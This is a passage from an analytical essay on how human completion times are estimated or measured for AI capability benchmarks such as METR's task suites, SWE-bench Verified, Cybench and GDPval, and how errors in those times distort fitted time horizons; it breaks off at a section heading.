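A METR researcher makes the estimate, sometimes after consulting an expert. The researcher usually has some evidence to work from, because METR had someone complete each task at least once to confirm that it was possible. This evidence is of four main kinds, each with its own weakness.

| Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| An informal run by a colleague | The colleague may know the solution, or may have worked on it between other jobs without a clock |
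| The measured time of a similar task | Small differences between tasks can change the time a lot |
| An expert's opinion | The expert may imagine someone equally expert |
| The sum of the task's parts | The list of parts leaves out dead ends and the work of fitting the parts together |

The first and third weaknesses resemble the gap between maintainers and outsiders. Someone who wrote a debugging task knows where the bug is and may find it hard to imagine having to look for it. On the issues from METR's own repository, outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. Even an estimator who judges the work correctly could be wrong by a large factor if they picture a well-informed colleague doing it instead of a contractor.

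Adding up estimates for a task's parts can also produce a total that is too high, because an overestimate adds more hours than an underestimate by the same factor removes. Suppose a task has two parts that each take four hours, and the researcher estimates one hour for the first and 16 for the second. Both estimates are wrong by a factor of four, but they add up to 17 hours instead of eight.

Adding up the times for a task's parts is also misleading if the parts don't depend on each other, as with separate mathematics problems. The METR researcher Cotra (2026) discusses this problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A footnote to the Planned Obsolescence post gives a less obvious case. Counting how often *Anna Karenina* mentions a horse might take one person ten hours, but 300 people with a page each could do it in a minute. METR tries to build tasks that are hard to divide,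 so that human time remains a reasonable measure of difficulty. For an estimated task, somebody has to judge both how long the work would take and whether it is really one task.

### How many task lengths are estimates

In the 2025 paper, 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks (22%) had estimated times. Across the whole collection, the share was 12%, because all the SWAA questions and RE-Bench problems had human baselines.

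The share is much higher in TH1.1, where Fithian puts it at 29% of the 228 tasks, or about 66. Combining this with METR's count of long tasks gives an approximate breakdown by length.

| Recorded length in TH1.1 | Tasks | Estimated | Share estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a minute (SWAA) | 66 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 minute to 8 hours | 131 | about 40 | about 31% |
| 8 hours or more | 31 | 26 | 84% |
| All | 228 | about 66 | 29% |

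Between the two suites, the number of estimated tasks roughly tripled, while the number of measured ones rose only from 148 to about 162. About three quarters of the net growth therefore came from tasks without a usable human time. Adding these tasks was a reasonable way to extend the suite quickly, but as a result TH1.1 has many more long tasks than its predecessor and hardly any more information about how long such tasks take people.

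Cotra refers to 19 tasks longer than eight hours, while METR's release announcement gives 31 of eight hours or more. Both counts can be right if 12 tasks, including the five RE-Bench problems, are recorded at exactly eight hours. The Planned Obsolescence footnote says that five of the 19 have measured baselines, but if those five are the RE-Bench problems, METR has no measured time above eight hours.

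These tasks matter most for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.6, which usually had six runs at each task, solved 14 of the 19 at least once and four every time. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do, and it doesn't account for errors in the estimated times. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because long tasks more often have "guesstimated" times.

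### How accurate the estimates are

METR tested its estimates on tasks that have both an estimated and a measured time. It made the estimates first, so the timings couldn't have influenced them. The METR note treats the measured times as correct and describes the errors with the same lognormal model it uses for baselines. The standard deviation of the error is 1.05 in natural logarithms, compared with 0.78 for a single successful baseline. One standard deviation is therefore a factor of about 2.9 (e^1.05), and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 3.8, which METR rounds to 4.

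| How METR obtained the length | Half of the results are within a factor of | 80% within | 95% within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 2.0 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| One successful baseline | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| Two successful baselines | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Four successful baselines | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

For a task that actually takes eight hours, the middle 80% of estimates would range from about two to 31 hours. Estimates also often put tasks in the wrong order. If one task takes twice as long as another and the errors are independent, the shorter task gets the higher estimate about one time in three. This still happens about one time in six when the longer task takes four times as long.

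By METR's figures, 1.8 independent estimates contain about as much information as one timed success. A more serious concern is that the errors may not be independent, since the same few researchers may have estimated many tasks. METR's model assumes that the errors are independent and that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. The note reports how large the errors were but not whether they tended to go in one direction.

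The 1.05 may also somewhat overstate the estimators' error on the tasks in the check, because it includes errors in the measured times that METR used as the truth. If each task in the check had two successful baselines, the estimators' own error would be √(1.05² − 0.55²), or about 0.89, and 80% of estimates would be within a factor of 3.1. With four baselines per task, it would be about 0.97, and 80% of estimates would be within a factor of 3.5.

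### The tasks missing from the check

METR could run the check only on tasks that somebody finished. Estimates are needed for the others, and those may be harder to judge.

An invented example shows how far apart the two groups can be. Suppose METR has 90 tasks that researchers estimate at four hours each, but 30 actually take one hour, 30 take four and 30 take 16. The spread is close to what METR found, and the estimates are right on average. Two people try each task, with an eight-hour limit. They differ in speed by the usual amount and fail only by running out of time.

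| True length | Tasks | At least one success | No success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 30 | 29 | 1 |
| 16 hours | 30 | 10 | 20 |

The check would cover the 69 tasks with a timed success. Among these, estimates that are too high outnumber those that are too low by three to one. METR might therefore conclude that its researchers tend to overestimate, even though 20 of the 21 tasks without a timed success, which keep their estimates, really take four times as long as recorded.

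Real estimates may not be this far off. A researcher who sees two people fail after a full day will probably raise a four-hour estimate, whereas the estimators in METR's check had no timings. Tasks that METR never offered to anyone don't go through this filter either. There is also a statistical reason to expect the very highest estimates to err in the opposite direction, and METR thinks that most of its longest recorded lengths are too long. The check can't show which effect is larger because it contains few or no tasks that long.

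### Estimating weeks of work

The problem grew with Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update, which extended the scale well beyond the old suite. The update includes an appendix on difficulty estimation and baselining.

With the same failure rate and pay as in the earlier week-long example, getting three successes on a month-long task would take about 1,000 hours of work and cost $100,000 before bonuses. Twenty-five tasks of that length would cost $2.5 million. Baselining them would also take many months, and newer models might have replaced the ones being tested by then.

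If estimates of long tasks are as accurate as those METR checked, the middle 80% of estimates for a task that takes 100 hours would run from 26 to 384 hours. The errors could be smaller for long projects because errors in estimating their many parts partly cancel, or larger because few people have completed several projects of the same kind and know how long each took.

It also becomes less clear what to estimate as tasks get longer. An eight-hour task is hard to divide among several people because decisions about one part keep affecting the others, but a month-long project can often go faster when several people work on different parts. Cotra reports a colleague's proposal to measure difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need alone. For METR's tasks, the two have been very similar up to perhaps 20 hours. Beyond that they could diverge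 quickly, and two careful estimators could give very different figures for the same project because one imagined a lone programmer and the other a team.

Evaluators can assess some kinds of work without knowing how long it would take a person. The November update also included open-ended tasks that required judgment. In one, METR researchers scored evaluations that models had designed, and Newsroom America reports that they considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both results are informative, though they can't be placed on the time-horizon chart.

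### What research on forecasting work has found

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own work to go faster than similar work has gone before. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of only 49 days.

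The same paper found that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's, so METR's estimates are not necessarily too short. When predicting for themselves, people pictured a plan that went smoothly and explained away earlier delays. A METR researcher predicting how long a contractor will take has no such plan. An expert who answers by imagining doing the task themselves may still make this error, so it could matter whether METR asks "How long would this take you?" or "How long would this take the people we hire?"

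Software companies also have trouble estimating effort and schedules. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) found that 60–80% of projects exceeded their planned effort or schedule, with an average overrun of 30–40%. This figure isn't directly comparable to METR's factor of four, because overestimates and underestimates offset each other in an average, which can be small even if individual estimates are far off. Companies can also meet an estimate by dropping features when time runs short, whereas METR's baseliners have to reach a fixed score.

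Grimstad and Jørgensen's *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-Based Estimates of Software Development Effort* (2007) offers a better comparison for METR's individual errors. Seven experienced professionals estimated 60 software tasks over three months, without being told that six of the tasks would come up twice. A person's two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average. Neither the task nor the estimator's general outlook had changed, so a good part of the error in a single estimate must be chance.

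### Forecasts in METR's developer trial

METR has evidence from its own research that people can badly misjudge how long work takes. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers worked on 246 real issues in projects they knew well. Issues were randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. Before starting, the developers forecast how long the work would take with and without AI.

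| | Change in completion time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Forecast by the developers beforehand | 24% shorter |
| The developers' own judgment afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

By these figures, the developers expected a job that takes 100 minutes without AI to take 76 minutes with it, but it actually took 119. They used AI tools from early 2025, so the measured slowdown is a poor guide to how AI affects developers now. Their errors of judgment are more relevant here, because they made them even though they knew the code, were experienced in the work and had chosen the issues themselves.

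The most worrying result for METR's estimates is that the developers' impression of the time saved, even just after they had done the work, was nearly as wrong as their forecast. A researcher who relies on a colleague's memory of an informal test run may therefore gain less than expected, unless the colleague recorded the time.

The trial's main result is about how much difference AI made, which is harder to judge than how long a job will take. It doesn't show that the developers were equally poor at forecasting how long issues would take. The trial used those forecasts to adjust for differences in issue size, which makes sense only if they at least helped to tell long issues from short ones. Estimates that are useful for ranking tasks can still be wrong about the number of hours.

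### Better estimates

The easiest improvement is to ask more people. If their errors are independent, averaging the logarithms of three estimates reduces the typical error from a factor of 2.9 to 1.8. But errors can be shared. In the developer trial, economists, machine-learning experts and the developers all wrongly expected a speed-up. The next table shows how much this matters by comparing independent errors with the case where half of the variance is common to all estimators.

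| Number of estimators | 80% of averages within a factor of, if errors are independent | The same, if half the variance is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Unlimited | 1.0 | 2.6 |

When estimators share the same errors, three of them give most of the available benefit, and increasing the number to ten adds little. It would be better to choose a few people with different backgrounds, such as a contractor who has done many baselines, a specialist in the field and a researcher who didn't write the task. They should write down their estimates before discussing them, since people tend to adjust their estimates towards the first number they hear.

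METR could use reference tasks to correct an error that all the estimators share. These would be tasks with measured times, mixed in with the unmeasured ones without telling the estimators which are which. If the estimators put the measured tasks at half their real length on average, METR could double their other estimates. Ten reference tasks would be enough to detect a bias of about a factor of two, and 40 would detect one of about 1.4. TH1.1 has roughly 90 measured HCAST tasks, but these are probably all shorter than eight hours, and someone who estimates two-hour tasks accurately may still misjudge a two-week one.

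A few long reference tasks would therefore be especially valuable. If the 26 estimated tasks of eight hours or more average 16 hours and half of all attempts succeed, one success on each would take about 830 hours of work, or $83,000 at $100 an hour before bonuses. Timing successes on only six would cost about $19,000, but would reveal a shared bias only if the bias exceeded a factor of about 2.5. METR would have to pick the six at random, because contractors would choose the easiest. It would also have to let people work well past eight hours. METR has already paid for 2,529 hours of baselines, so finding enough suitable specialists is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost.

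Timing the parts of a task separately saves money when failure is common. Suppose half of the people who attempt a 40-hour task fail after working the full time. Each success then takes 80 hours of work on average. If METR splits the task into five eight-hour parts with equal and independent risks of failure, getting one success on every part takes about 46 hours on average, because each failure uses up eight hours instead of 40.

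Each new person has to learn what the previous ones did. If this takes about 80 minutes, as it did for the outsiders in METR's repository, four handovers add more than five hours that a single worker wouldn't need. Dividing the work also takes time, and Cotra guesses that splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for people with no overall view of it might take two months. That time has to be included, because whoever splits the project also makes some of the hardest decisions for the baseliners. The method suits long projects with natural stages better than the tightly connected eight-hour tasks METR has mostly used.

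METR could also combine estimates with the timed attempts it has. One successful baseline is more accurate than one estimate, but combining them is more accurate than using either alone, unless the baseline comes from the one person fast enough to finish within a time limit. With METR's error figures, the baseline should get 64% of the weight and the estimate 36%. If a researcher estimates eight hours and the only successful baseliner takes three, the weighted geometric mean is about 4.3 hours.

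Failures can be used in the same way. If a researcher estimates a task at four hours, two people might then work on it for eight hours without finishing. If the estimate has METR's usual uncertainty, and each failure is taken to mean that the person needed more than eight hours, the best guess rises to about 14 hours. That guess would be too high if they failed because they lacked the expertise, so this method still requires knowing why people failed.

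The AI agents' results are also a sensible way to decide which estimates to review. Fithian's analysis gives every task a difficulty for AIs, and a task that is much easier for models than other tasks of the same recorded length may have an estimate that is too high. Changing the estimates to fit the models' results would be circular, because the human times would then partly reflect what AI can do, and the time horizon is supposed to measure AI against an independent scale.

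A language model could estimate times cheaply enough to cover every task. METR's February 2026 progress report mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts as one way to study how much time agents save. That also requires a figure for how long the work would have taken without them. A model's estimates would need to be tested in the same way as a researcher's, on tasks whose measured times it hadn't seen. Ten estimates from the same model wouldn't be independent, since most of its errors would probably recur.

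Finally, METR could publish a range for each estimated task. An entry such as "8 hours, estimated, probably 2 to 31" would show readers how uncertain the estimate is and let outside analysts account for that, as ErnestScribbler did for the suite as a whole. METR should base the range on its record of past errors rather than on the estimator's confidence, since even the students' worst-case forecasts were too short on average.

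## Human times in other benchmarks

METR pays people to make timed attempts at most of its shorter tasks, but few other benchmark designers do. Others usually ask someone to estimate how long a task would take, or they reuse a figure produced for another purpose, such as the winning time in a hacking contest or the price of a freelance job. The results are all quoted in minutes or hours, but they refer to different people working under different conditions.

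### The four ranges of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. An agent receives an issue and the code, and passes if its change makes the project's tests succeed. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after 93 developers had screened a larger benchmark for faulty issues. Three developers examined each issue and estimated how long a fix would take, using four ranges: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or over four hours.

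The annotators estimated these times without fixing the issues themselves. OpenAI asked them to imagine an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. The annotators put about 90% of the issues into the two shortest ranges and three issues into the longest.

To calculate time horizons, Kwa and colleagues assigned each issue a single time, the geometric mean of the two ends of its range. They capped the longest range at 16 hours, and their figure for the shortest range implies that it starts at one minute. They also had baseliners make seven attempts at six of the issues.

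| Annotated range | Length METR used | What METR's baseliners needed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 min | 8, 26, 67 and 84 min on four issues |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 30 min | not tested |
| 1 to 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 to 3 hours on two issues |
| Over 4 hours | 8 hours | not tested |

Three of the four "under 15 minutes" issues took longer than 15 minutes, and one took more than five times as long. The geometric mean of the four times is 33 minutes, over eight times the length METR had assigned. Ordinary differences between people can't easily explain this, because even if each issue took a typical outsider the full 15 minutes, METR's usual spread would produce a geometric mean this high only about 2% of the time.

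The baseliners lacked the few hours of preparation that the imagined engineer had, so this doesn't prove that the annotators judged badly. The eight-minute fix may have needed no knowledge of the project, while the 67- and 84-minute ones look much like the small jobs in METR's own repository, where outsiders lost about 80 minutes. The two longer issues fit the same explanation, since both baseliners finished within the annotated range. A two-hour issue would have taken about 17 hours if unfamiliarity multiplied every time by eight. Two issues are very few, but they suggest that the annotations are much too short for outsiders on small fixes and roughly right on larger ones. This uneven error also distorts the benchmark's doubling time.

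Part of the gap comes from how METR converted time ranges into single times. If METR had used a lower limit of five minutes instead of one for the shortest range, that range would have converted to 8.7 minutes, and the baseliners would have taken about four times as long instead of eight.

The ranges lose information even when annotators choose the correct one. If true lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within a range, using the midpoint adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.40 for the two middle ranges, about half that of a single timed attempt. For a range from 1 to 15 minutes, the standard deviation is 0.78, the same as for a single timed attempt.

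### Contest times and simulated networks

Cybench, introduced by Zhang, Perry and colleagues in 2024, contains 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find a hidden piece of text. Its human time for each task is the first-solve time, which is how long the fastest team took in the competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes. The agents in the original paper, working without hints, solved no task with a first-solve time above 11 minutes.

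A contest log is accurate to the minute, but the fastest team's time is a poor estimate of a typical expert's. The size of the error depends on the number of entrants. The table assumes that teams differ as much as METR's baseliners do and that all start at once.

| Teams attempting the task | Fastest time as a share of the typical time | Typical time if the fastest is 11 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 37 min |
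| 100 | 14% | 78 min |
| 1,000 | 8% | 138 min |

A task from a large contest can therefore look half as long as an identical task from a small one, and Cybench combines contests of different sizes. Team members can also try different ideas at the same time. The winning team may include someone who has seen a similar weakness before, and the figure does not account for teams that never solve the task.

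Other features of contests lengthen the recorded times. The clock starts when the organisers release a task, but a team may work on other tasks first, and people eat and sleep during a weekend contest. The team that first solved the hardest task, after 24 hours 54 minutes, may have worked on it for far fewer hours, or several members may have worked on it for most of that time. So first-solve times probably understate how long the short tasks take a lone specialist, and for the longest tasks they could be too low or too high.

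For *Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons* (2026), Lyptus Research recruited ten security practitioners to supply human times for tasks from existing benchmarks, then calculated horizons by METR's method. Practitioners are a much better reference than contest winners. But with only ten people, one practitioner's habits can affect the times for many tasks, and a web security specialist may be slow at breaking encryption.

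The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses estimated human times for its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many computers. In a range called The Last Ones, an attacker takes over a company's network in 32 steps. The institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours. In its April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the institute estimated 20 hours. The two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, which is small given that one in five of METR's estimates are off by a factor of almost four.

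The institute also estimated how long parts of the attack would take a human. In the earlier paper, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, which account for about six of the estimated 14 hours. Even if the total is wrong, the estimate is useful because it shows that the remaining steps take longer on average. It can't support a precise time horizon, which requires many tasks of different lengths.

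### Professionals' reports and freelance prices

OpenAI's GDPval covers a much wider range of work than programming. Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) asked professionals in 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, to turn pieces of their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering design, into tasks. The completion times they reported averaged about seven hours, and some tasks took weeks.

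These reported times are for people who have full context, such as a nurse who knows the ward when writing a care plan or an accountant who has seen last year's books. The times are also recalled or estimated, and the developers in METR's trial did both poorly when asked how much time AI saved them.

GDPval grades a model by having other professionals compare its work with the human's, without knowing which is which, and say which they prefer. The hours are not used in grading. A model that wins half of these comparisons has produced work as good as an expert's about half the time, on tasks that average seven hours, but this doesn't mean it has a seven-hour time horizon. Estimating a horizon would require showing how the model's results change between one-hour and twenty-hour tasks. It would also require choosing a pass mark, since work that loses to that of an expert with 14 years of experience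 can still be usable.

SWE-Lancer has no human times. Miserendino and colleagues (2025) collected about 1,400 freelance programming jobs from the website Upwork, for which clients had paid over $1 million in total. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a July 2025 survey of human times in other benchmarks, reports that the success rate of OpenAI's o1 wasn't significantly correlated with a job's price. Price looks like a reasonable substitute for hours, because freelancers should demand more for longer jobs, and in January 2026 one of METR's researchers still had no explanation for the result.

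Price may be a poor measure of hours. Clients pay more for urgent repairs and can raise the price of a job that nobody has managed to finish, so the price may reflect impatience or earlier failures as well as work. Another possibility is that price tracks hours well, but hours may be a poor predictor of how hard these particular jobs are for a model. Distinguishing between these explanations would require timing some of the freelancers. Converting dollars to hours also requires an hourly rate, so a $1,000 job is 10 hours at $100 an hour and 20 hours at $50.

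### Timed computer use

Benchmarks for operating a computer through its screen include human completion times, partly because the tasks are so short. OSWorld asks an agent to do things like change a setting or edit a spreadsheet. Its designers had computer science students try the tasks without having seen them before. *Where's my ten minute AGI* puts the students' median time at about 112 seconds and their success rate at about 73%. WebArena tests agents on copies of websites such as online shops. Its designers published recordings of people doing the tasks, and METR used those recordings to get its human times for WebArena.

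In its survey, METR divided all of OSWorld's times by the overall success rate of 72.36% to account for failures. This lengthens every time by 38% and raises the median to 155 seconds. A uniform correction is too large for easy tasks and too small for hard ones. If people succeed at 95% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones, the proper increases are 5% and 150%. In that case, the uniform correction understates the length of hard tasks relative to easy ones by more than half.

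Despite these problems, the OSWorld times are better than most in one way, because they come from timing people who were new to the task. This is close to what METR does with its baseliners. The students lacked professional experience, but few of these tasks require it.

### How good the annotations are

In a July 2025 survey, METR calculated time horizons for nine existing benchmarks and graded their human data on a three-level scale. The highest grade was for benchmarks where people had attempted every task. The middle grade was for approximate annotations or human data on a random sample of the tasks, and the lowest was for durations that were only estimated.

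METR's descriptions of how it obtained the times show how improvised some of them were:

| Benchmark | Content | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Average of two experts' reported times |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | A METR researcher answered 28 questions, 24 of them correctly |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming puzzles | The same researcher's remembered times: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard |
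| Mock AIME | A 15-question mathematics exam | The three-hour limit, divided up by assumption |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |
| RLBench | Robot-arm tasks | Length of a demonstration |

For the mathematics exam, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which gives about 5 minutes for the first question and 24 for the last. METR then divided each time by the estimated share of good students who would solve the question, from 98% for the first to 10% for the last. This raises the estimate for the last question to almost four hours, longer than the whole exam. The estimated success rates therefore account for more of the difference between easy and hard questions than the assumed times do.

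METR also found that models' success rates fell much more steeply with human completion time on LiveCodeBench than on its own tasks. For the two slopes to match, LiveCodeBench's hard puzzles would have to take people about 40 times as long as its easy ones, rather than the five times METR assumed. METR considers a 40-fold difference unlikely and suspects that hard puzzles differ from easy ones in more than the time they take.

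Video length was the worst of these measures. A person can skip to the relevant part, so the length isn't a good estimate of human time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR left the benchmark out of its main results for this reason.

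METR considers each benchmark's result noisy and says the estimated trend is fairly sensitive to the distribution of task lengths. The survey's evidence for a general trend is that several benchmarks with different faults show trends in the same direction.

*WeirdML time horizons* used a language model's predictions of human times for all 17 of its machine-learning tasks, and compared them with a person's estimates for only three, made by the post's author. Most benchmarks ignore the fact that the length of a task with a continuous score depends on the pass mark. A rough solution might take an hour and a very good one a week. *WeirdML time horizons* therefore gave each task five lengths, for scores from 25% to 95%.

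### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI has begun to apply human times to its own staff's work, which has no fixed task list. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorted the requests that researchers gave to coding agents by the estimated time a person would need. An AI classifier then judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI didn't explain who or what made the time estimates, or whether anyone checked them against timed work.

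It did exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can change the success rate a lot. If 30 of 100 tasks have an uncertain outcome and the agent succeeds on 32 of the other 70, the reported success rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) gave newer figures. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the task lengths were again estimates of human effort, and OpenAI had updated its method.

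| Estimated human time | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve through the middle of the two ranges gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. The calculation is rough because two points determine the curve. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents. If they began to hand over work that suited agents better, the success rate would rise even if the models had not improved. The figures would understate the improvement if success encouraged researchers to hand over harder work of the same length.

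The estimates also do not specify who would be doing the task. A task that takes two hours for an OpenAI researcher who wrote the surrounding code could take a contractor a day.

### The conventions side by side

| Benchmark | What is recorded | By whom | Context of the reference person | Failed human attempts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST | Average time of successes | Timed contractors | New to the code | Left out | With four successes, usually within a factor of 1.6 |
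| SWE-bench Verified | One of four ranges | Developers' judgment | A few hours in the codebase | None, as nobody attempts the fix | Fourfold ranges; short fixes take outsiders much longer |
| Cybench | Fastest team's time | Contest log | Specialists new to the task | Left out | Exact, but depends on the number of teams |
| GDPval | Reported working time | The professional who set the task | Full | None recorded | Depends on memory and judgment |
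| OSWorld | Time taken | Students | New to the task | METR corrects with one overall rate | Good for times, poor for the correction |
| The Last Ones | Estimated hours | UK AI Security Institute | Expert attacker | None, as it is an estimate | Two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 |
| SWE-Lancer | Price | Client | Varies by freelancer | May raise the price | No hours recorded |
| OpenAI's research tasks | Range of estimated hours | OpenAI | Unstated | None, as it is an estimate | Twofold ranges |

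Issue 1 from METR's own repository, the crash that a maintainer fixed in 5 minutes and an outsider in 81, shows how much these differences can change the length given for a single task. The other lengths in the table are calculated from these two times and figures given earlier.

| Convention | Recorded length | How it follows |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST | 81 min | The outsider's time |
| GDPval | 5 min | The maintainer reports the time accurately |
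| SWE-bench Verified | 3.9 min, or 30 min | The annotator picks the shortest range, or the next one |
| Cybench | 11 min | The fastest of 100 outsiders |
| OSWorld, as METR adjusts it | 112 min | 81 minutes divided by 72.36% |
| Expert estimate, as for a cyber range | 21 min to 5 hours | 80% of estimates, if they are as accurate as METR's |
| SWE-Lancer | 56 min to 2.7 hours | A price of $135 (81 minutes at $100 an hour), converted back at $144 or $50 an hour |

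An agent with a 50% chance of completing jobs like this one would have a time horizon of about 4 minutes by one convention and nearly two hours by another.

### Which comparisons are sound

Comparing two models on the same benchmark is safest, because an error that multiplies every recorded task length by the same factor doesn't change the ratio of the models' horizons. For the same reason, growth rates are easier to compare across benchmarks than horizons are, as long as the error doesn't vary with task length. When METR checked SWE-bench Verified, it found that the error can vary with task length.

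Horizons from different benchmarks are comparable only if the gap between them is much larger than differences in timing conventions could produce. The gap for computer use is large enough, since METR's survey found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning. OSWorld and HCAST both time people who are new to the task, and METR's correction for failures changes OSWorld's task lengths by only a factor of 1.4, so most of the gap must come from the agents. OSWorld reports inaccurate mouse clicks in over three quarters of the failures examined. The exact size of the gap is less certain, because METR had only an overall score for each agent and had to assume how quickly success falls with task length.

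Directly comparing human times is unsound for most other pairs of benchmarks. A Cybench task listed at 11 minutes may take a typical specialist more than an hour. The times for a 20-hour cyber range and a 20-hour software task share a unit but are not otherwise comparable.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's scale with the records of AI companies. At 80% success, Naam found that time horizons on METR's scale were 33 times as long as those of the same models inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Naam concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in real research, which is messier.

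Naam converted METR's horizons from ECI, an index that combines results on many benchmarks, instead of using measured ones. More importantly, the human times on the two sides may be for different kinds of people. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. If that means 12 minutes for a researcher who knows the code, the closest evidence of how much longer an outsider would take is the 5- to 18-fold gap between maintainers and outsiders on small jobs in METR's repository. Adjusting for this would reduce the 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold.

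A gap of that size would still support Naam's main point. It would also be consistent with METR's test on open-source projects, where none of the agent's reviewed work was ready to merge. But the factor of 33 can't be read as the difference between benchmarks and reality until OpenAI says whose time it estimates.

Human times for short tasks call for extra caution even when the conventions match. METR's conversion puts the great majority of SWE-bench Verified issues at either 3.9 or 30 minutes, within the range where Fithian found that human time poorly predicts difficulty for AIs. Fithian recommends that anyone who publishes a time horizon also publish plots of how well human time predicts the models' results, especially for new benchmarks.

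Having the same people attempt tasks from two benchmarks is a direct way to compare the benchmarks' human times. Seven attempts were enough to expose the problem with SWE-bench Verified's shortest time range. About ten randomly chosen tasks from each benchmark would show whether one benchmark's times are roughly three times longer than the other's. For tasks of an hour or two, this would cost a few thousand dollars.

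## How random timing errors change a time horizon

Recorded task lengths scatter around the true ones even within a single benchmark. METR measured the standard deviation of this error, in natural logarithms, as 0.78 for one successful baseline and 1.05 for a researcher's estimate. Over 228 tasks, these errors largely cancel in the average task length, but not in the curve METR fits to the agents' results.

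The curve predicts success from t, the recorded task length. An error in t puts a task in the wrong place on the horizontal axis, and many such errors change the shape of the curve. If an agent is lucky on a few runs, the error is in the outcome instead, which makes the horizon less precise without pushing it in a particular direction.

### How noise flattens the curve

In a hypothetical suite, equal numbers of tasks truly take 16 hours, four hours, one hour, 15 minutes and so on down to a few seconds. In this example, METR records half of the lengths correctly, a quarter at four times the true length and a quarter at one fourth of it. These errors have a standard deviation of 0.98 in natural log units, slightly less than that of the errors in METR's actual estimates. Two agents attempt the tasks, one with a true horizon of one hour and the other with 16 hours, and both have a slope β of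 1.

| Recorded length | One-hour agent, correct lengths | One-hour agent, noisy lengths | 16-hour agent, correct lengths | 16-hour agent, noisy lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 76% | 98% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 94% | 92% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 24% | 80% | 76% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 11% | 50% | 60% |
| 64 hours | no tasks | 6% | no tasks | 50% |

Half of the tasks recorded at 15 minutes really take 15 minutes, and the one-hour agent passes 80% of those. A quarter take only about four minutes, and it passes 94% of them. The remaining quarter take an hour, and it passes 50%. Its overall success rate on tasks recorded at 15 minutes is therefore 76%. The hour-long tasks lower the rate more than the four-minute tasks raise it, because an agent that already passes 80% has little room to do better. The agent's 80% horizon therefore falls from 15 minutes to about 12. Its 50%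 horizon stays at about an hour because errors in the two directions balance there.

The 16-hour agent's horizon is at the upper end of the suite's task lengths. Some four-hour tasks are wrongly recorded at 16 hours, and there are no 64-hour tasks to offset them, so the agent's success rate on tasks recorded at 16 hours rises to 60%. The tasks recorded at 64 hours really take 16, so the agent passes half of them. Fitting METR's curve to all the tasks gives a 50% horizon of about 30 hours, nearly twice the true one. The 80% horizon hardly moves, because the curve becomes flatter, which lowers it, but also shifts to the right, which raises it.

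Until 3 March 2026, a penalty on steep slopes in METR's fitting program had a similar flattening effect, making every curve slightly too shallow. According to METR's March note on modelling assumptions, this tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. A strong model passes most tasks in the suite, so its curve reaches 50% near or beyond the longest tasks in the suite, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

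### Why the longest recorded lengths are probably too long

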